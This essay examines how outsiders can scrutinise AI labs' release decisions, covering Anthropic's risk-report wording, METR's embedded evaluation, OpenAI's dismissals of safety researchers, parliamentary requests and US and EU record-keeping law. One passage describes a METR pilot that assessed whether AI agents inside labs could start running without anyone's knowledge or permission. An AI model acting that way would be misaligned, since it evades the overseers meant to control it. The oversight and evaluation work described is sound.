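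A transcript of a formal safety meeting might have contained none of this, because flattery is not among the dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. The company also expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. A record limited to the Safety Advisory Group would have missed the whole decision. If executives did discuss the testers' unease at a launch meeting, a verbatim record of that meeting would have shown whether anybody mentioned the figures on daily use.

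### Two versions of an Anthropic sentence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A lab that uses its models to help build new ones could advance too fast for outsiders or its own safety staff to keep up.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two there and said it was more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

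METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

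In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought, based on the published evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

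The public sentence left out Anthropic's doubt. It wasn't false, since the company's best estimate was below two in both versions. Hansard's reporters can make the same mistake when they cut an "I think" that the speaker meant.

It is unclear whether a transcript would have exposed the difference. Anthropic might have settled the wording at a meeting, or an editor might have shortened the passage without one. METR found the gap by comparing two documents, and any reader with both could have done the same. The simplest remedy would have been to publish the central estimate, the range around it and the sentence about exceeding two.

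Trade secrets would also have limited what a transcript could reveal. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It would presumably redact the same material from a verbatim record of its researchers discussing those figures. The public might then see the hedges without the numbers behind them, though in this case the hedges were what was missing.

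The previous risk report, from February, had a different fault. Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk in any case. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release. A transcript would probably not have helped, because the speakers would have repeated the wrong count unless someone at the meeting had looked at the individual answers.

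Anthropic's August report also disclosed a gap in its use of filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Meeting transcripts from those eleven months couldn't have revealed a fault that nobody in the room knew about, but they might have helped an investigator later by showing who had assured colleagues that the filters were working and whether anyone had asked how they knew.

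### A delay that the headlines got wrong

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. It would wait longer if progress by January was not good enough.

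Several news outlets described this as a pause in releasing a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model. Nolan (2026) used the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but explained in the article that the company had pushed back training. Lotz (2026) had a more accurate headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The difference is large because a company that pauses a release already has a finished model, which its staff may be using, while a company that delays pretraining doesn't have the model yet.

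The confusion had some basis, because the same essay covered delays to training, public release and internal use. In passages Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. He wrote that it had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

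Very little is known about how Anthropic decided on any of these delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and attributes the training delay to a wish for a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. None of the articles by Ortutay, Johnson and Nolan mentions a meeting or a vote, describes the role of the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or gives the date of the decision. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, so investors might want to know whether the company had decided on the delay before then.

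There is no evidence that Amodei misdescribed the delay, so there is no known gap between what Anthropic decided and what it told the public for a transcript to expose. A notice of a few lines would have been more useful to most readers. It could have stated the model, the stage of development, the date of the decision, who made it, and what Anthropic would have to achieve before training began. Without those conditions, nobody outside the company can judge in January whether it has kept its word.

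Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts dismissed them. Unlike a notice, a transcript of the meeting would let readers check Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay. It might also show whether anyone had argued for three months instead of six weeks.

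Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, but labs that keep delays quiet for fear of alarming investors now have at least one case in which the share price rose.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that until the previous week staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

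OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired the three for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) also reports the company's position that the three had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI answered the letter with both an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

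The three researchers answered each allegation. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and they wrote that OpenAI was still improvising its policies at the time. Mikita Balesni had been discussing a possible agreement with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and understood that senior people supported the work. Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

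Outsiders can't tell who is right. Much of the dispute is about what the researchers were allowed to do, and written permission could have settled that. A transcript of a release meeting would have helped only if a senior person had happened to approve Balesni's outside discussions at that meeting. Much of the disputed conduct took place in conversations with people at other organisations, and OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers was an employment decision. A short signed note of what Korbak could share with METR, and who had agreed to it, would have protected both him and the company.

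Staff who believe the three researchers' account of why they lost their jobs will be more careful about what they say, even if that account is wrong. Published transcripts with names would probably add to their caution, because an engineer's objection to a launch would appear under her name. Publicity made some of the Vietnamese delegates less critical, even though they did not work for the ministers they were questioning.

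Still, a named record could give her some protection. If OpenAI dismissed her a month after she objected to a launch, she would have dated proof of her objection, and managers who knew this might hesitate to dismiss her. But the record would protect her only after she had spoken, and someone already frightened may prefer to say nothing.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI staff took a public position by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only one of seven reviewers who wanted to wait. A lab that published names from such a small review could start by naming the executives who answer objections and not the staff who raise them, though colleagues might still guess who those staff were.

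The evidence for the fear is thin. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and no longer worked with the colleagues they described. Nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's safety staff before and after the dismissals, and the most frightened staff would be the least likely to answer candidly.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Most of these stories became public because something went wrong, or because someone sued, lost a job or fell out with the chief executive. Reporters rarely hear about a meeting in which a reviewer raises a doubt, the lab runs another test and the model turns out to be fine. Even Kolter's evidence that his committee had delayed models, which favours OpenAI, came out only because Musk sued the company.

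This makes it impossible to say how often the gaps occur. Suppose a lab holds 100 release reviews and newspapers report on only two, both of them cases where executives misled their colleagues. The company would look dishonest every time to the public, whether executives misled colleagues in only those two reviews or in 40 of the 100.

Each source is also selective in a different way. Lawyers look for testimony that damages the other side, evaluators publish what their agreement with the lab allows, and labs choose which mistakes to admit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic had admitted in August, but added the condition that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the report cannot check.

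The cases may also make transcripts look less useful than they would be. Formal meetings hardly appear in them, because journalists and lawyers mostly relied on emails, memos and people's memories, and the labs have not released records of the meetings. Some of those meetings may have included long, serious arguments. To find out, someone would have to pick ordinary release decisions without knowing how the models turned out, and read the records.

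## Who can read the labs' internal records now, and on what terms

No outsider seems to have had the job of reading a lab's records of ordinary release decisions. The evaluator METR has come closest, with a team that studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026. This kind of arrangement, in which a lab lets a few outsiders read its records in confidence and tell the public what they think, is the main alternative to a Hansard. Regulators, parliamentary committees and shareholders can sometimes read a lab's papers too, on very different terms.

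### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

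METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

Readers can check only part of this. The main evidence METR could publish was benchmark scores, which implied progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing them gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from almost no change to Anthropic making almost three years of its old progress every year. METR settled near two partly because of evidence it could not show. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the public argument as only the part that METR had permission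 to make.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic gave it, which lists training metrics, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. The summary doesn't mention minutes or notes of any meeting where Anthropic decided to train, use or release a model. But METR did get deployment information that outsiders never see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that METR's evidence included the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, even for models the company never released.

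METR also found evidence that a transcript of a release meeting would probably have left out. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff clicked an emoji to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone working inside the company can come across such a poll and ask staff what they meant.

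### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR said at the top of its report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The omitted items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

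This is much better than silence, because when a lab leaves an objection out of a system card, readers can't tell that anything is missing. METR's table shows what kind of evidence is missing, but not which conclusion it supports. The missing evidence about bottlenecks may be the most serious loss, because whether the acceleration continues depends largely on them.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. It could decline individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders could have used that figure to test Anthropic's claims about how seriously it takes safety. They know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

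Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

In mid-October, before the assessment had finished, Anthropic announced wider access, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it also decides which items belong in them, so how much it can redact depends on how broadly it reads the categories.

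Anthropic presents this access as an alternative to publishing the material. It wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December how governments could help embedded evaluators. The suggestions would cover who funds the evaluators and how they stay independent.

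### An earlier trial with four companies

Labs used to share their internal records on looser terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

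A company could leave the pilot without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The public report names four participants, but under these rules a fifth could have joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left without readers knowing.

METR also flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It said companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note to readers. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the pilot's design and its own judgement calls. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

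The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's previous agreements. By the autumn METR was also describing every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. So evaluators can get better terms over time, at least from a willing company. But METR noted in November that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, so the pressure it described in the pilot remains.

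### Parliament asks to read the rest

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, soon asked for METR's full report on Anthropic, though the company had not chosen him as a reader. He wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, requesting it by 4 December or else an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

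Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the missing information, because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). White gave this one explanation for all the redactions together. White also accepted that withholding the evidence made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

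Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He has asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

If Anthropic only wants to keep its methods from competitors, it should be able to tolerate a few members of parliament reading its records under strict conditions. But it has some reason for caution, because a parliamentary committee can publish what it holds. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee ordered a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and it published many of them the following month. METR has agreed to let Anthropic redact METR's reports, but a committee would decide for itself what the public should see.

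A Commons committee can order people in Britain to produce papers, but it can do little to punish a refusal, and most of Anthropic's records are in California. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company instead, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. American courts can enforce a congressional subpoena, though that can take a long time.

### Questions on the public record

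The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already questioned the labs in public on 13 October, and Parliament publishes transcripts of such sessions. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) begins with four independent witnesses, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta appeared an hour later, followed by two senior officials and the head of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government.

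Members put the former employees' evidence straight to the company representatives, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), so the order of the witnesses mattered. A release meeting has nobody like an opposition politician to challenge what executives say, but the committee played a similar role for an afternoon. The most striking allegation is in the headline of Koopman's (2026) *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*.

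The witnesses also had legal protection. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights covers committee witnesses as well as members, so a former employee can criticise a lab in evidence without risking a libel suit in Britain. It doesn't bind American courts, which might still hear a claim that a witness had broken a confidentiality agreement.

The session was less useful for learning how the labs decide on releases. Three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, and none had a title suggesting they made release decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions beforehand, but they were general, such as whether the law should require safety tests before release. Company policy staff can answer those without knowing who objected to the last launch.

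Still, the record was in use within weeks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, cites question numbers from its hearings to support its claims. A reader who doubts its claim that AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks can look up the cited answers and see who gave them.

The same report warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the UK's AI Security Institute access to a new model before release. The report also listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the British system. Voluntary access had already failed in September, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

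### What the law makes labs write down

No law seems to require labs to keep a transcript or minutes of release meetings, but several laws now require them to document something about how they decide.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If it does, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore get roughly the same notice of redactions that METR negotiated at Anthropic, and an investigator who suspects a false statement could ask for the original. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has broadly similar requirements,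 but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

European rules come closest to covering the release decision itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), while Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally before release. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The public may get a summary at most. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand further documents and impose fines.

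The AI Office in Brussels is already entitled to an account of how these companies made their release decisions, but each company writes its own account. It might say that the chief executive approved the launch after considering the safety committee's advice, which would be true even if the committee had advised waiting. The AI Office could ask for the committee's papers if something in the account made its staff suspicious.

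American federal policy is less settled. Anthropic says that companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor could check whether a lab had followed its own release procedure without judging whether the model was safe. It isn't clear yet how much of what the auditors find will become public.

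The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike METR, which can only report a concern, these evaluators would work for a government that could act on it.

### Why company lawyers want thin minutes

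Unlike METR and Parliament, shareholders have a legal route to the labs' board records. Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial arm and Google's parent company are all Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing by directors.

Shareholders can use a company's internal records as evidence in a suit against its directors, as one did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder inspected the board's records and found no regular discussion of food safety. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the minutes did not show that they had told the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the lack of discussion supported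 the claim that the board had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the safety of the 737 MAX.

A lab's directors would therefore be unwise to leave safety out of their minutes. But the law gives them a reason to record only that they discussed it, and not what each of them said. In an imaginary meeting, the minutes state that the board reviewed the cybersecurity tests, questioned management and approved the release. A transcript of the same meeting shows an engineer warning that nobody has tried the model with the tools customers will use, and the chair replying, "We'll look at that after launch." The chair may have had a good reason, such as a plan to release the model to only fifty customers at first. But if one of those customers suffers a serious break-in, the claimant's lawyer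 will read the chair's reply to a jury that already knows about the break-in.

Company lawyers commonly advise against recording meetings, and favour minutes that list topics and decisions without saying who argued what. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records it has, and destroying a recording at that point could look like hiding evidence, so it is safer for the company never to make one.

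In 2025, Delaware gave companies more reason to keep brief minutes. Before then, shareholders could sometimes obtain emails as well as formal papers. In a 2019 case against Palantir, a data company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that a company that does its formal business by email may have to hand over the emails. The 2025 amendments generally limit inspection to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes and the papers that directors received. A shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent, such as emails. A board with brief, regular minutes is therefore better protected than one with none, and probably than one with a full transcript.

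Section 220 also gives shareholders better access to the records of boards than to those of labs' safety staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to management, so a shareholder would probably see its advice only if the directors had received it. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a shareholder in the commercial arm probably has no right to its minutes. Section 220 became more useful at Anthropic when the company listed on the stock market in November. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission. Investors holding $2 million of shares in a listed company of this type can sue directors who don't.

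A company that adopted a voluntary Hansard would give up these protections while its competitors kept theirs. Congress addressed a similar worry among pilots by restricting the use of cockpit recordings, and a lab's lawyers would probably want a comparable law before they let anyone record a release meeting.

### A reader or a public record

| Reader | What it can see | Can the lab refuse? | What the public gets |
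|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, documents and staff | Yes | A report that Anthropic can redact |
| Commons committee | Public testimony, and any papers it obtains | In practice, often | Transcripts, and papers it chooses to publish |
| EU's AI Office | The lab's own account of how it decided | Not without risking a fine | A summary at most |
| Delaware shareholders | Board minutes and papers | Only on limited grounds | Extracts, if somebody sues |

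An evaluator inside the company can learn more than a published transcript would show about how a decision was made outside the meeting. If the safety committee meets for ten minutes and agrees on everything, the evaluator can ask what happened the day before. But METR was studying research speed, so to examine release decisions, the current evaluators would need an explicit right to see release papers and chat, and to question the people who made the decision. Staff might also move sensitive conversations to the phone once they knew that evaluators read their messages. They should be less tempted to do so than if the records were published, since the evaluator needn't name anyone. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, quotes one researcher anonymously.

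Confidential reading also protects secrets better than publication does. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, but a company can share it under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. Confidential reading still carries risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had tried to reach internal data in May, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds the secrets of several competing labs is an obvious target, and it is much smaller than any of those labs.

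Given Anthropic's heavy redactions, a published transcript might be mostly blacked out. Publishing it would then add little to what METR already provides.

A release meeting is different, though, because much of what people say in it isn't technical. Anthropic could, for example, black out an estimate of algorithmic progress without hiding that two reviewers wanted another month and an executive overruled them. A lab would probably need to hide less of such a transcript than METR's experience suggests.

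Independence is the weakest part of the current arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. During the assessment, one member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

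Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can become too polite. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of about 46 hours of recordings secretly made by Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. In the recordings, a senior colleague called one of the bank's deals "legal but shady". After the examiners had questioned the bank about the deal, another colleague worried that this would discourage Goldman from sharing such information in future. The New York Fed rejected the criticism that followed the release. METR's reasons for being lenient about redactions in its pilot were much the same as that colleague's, but METR published them itself.

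The public has some grounds for trusting METR, which has twice disagreed with Anthropic in print. In May METR wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold that the company said it had not reached. Readers could weigh the first criticism because it concerned a published argument and a survey of 16 people. They have to take METR's word for much of the second, and anyone who already suspects that METR is too close to the labs has no way to check. Cotra has argued that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement.
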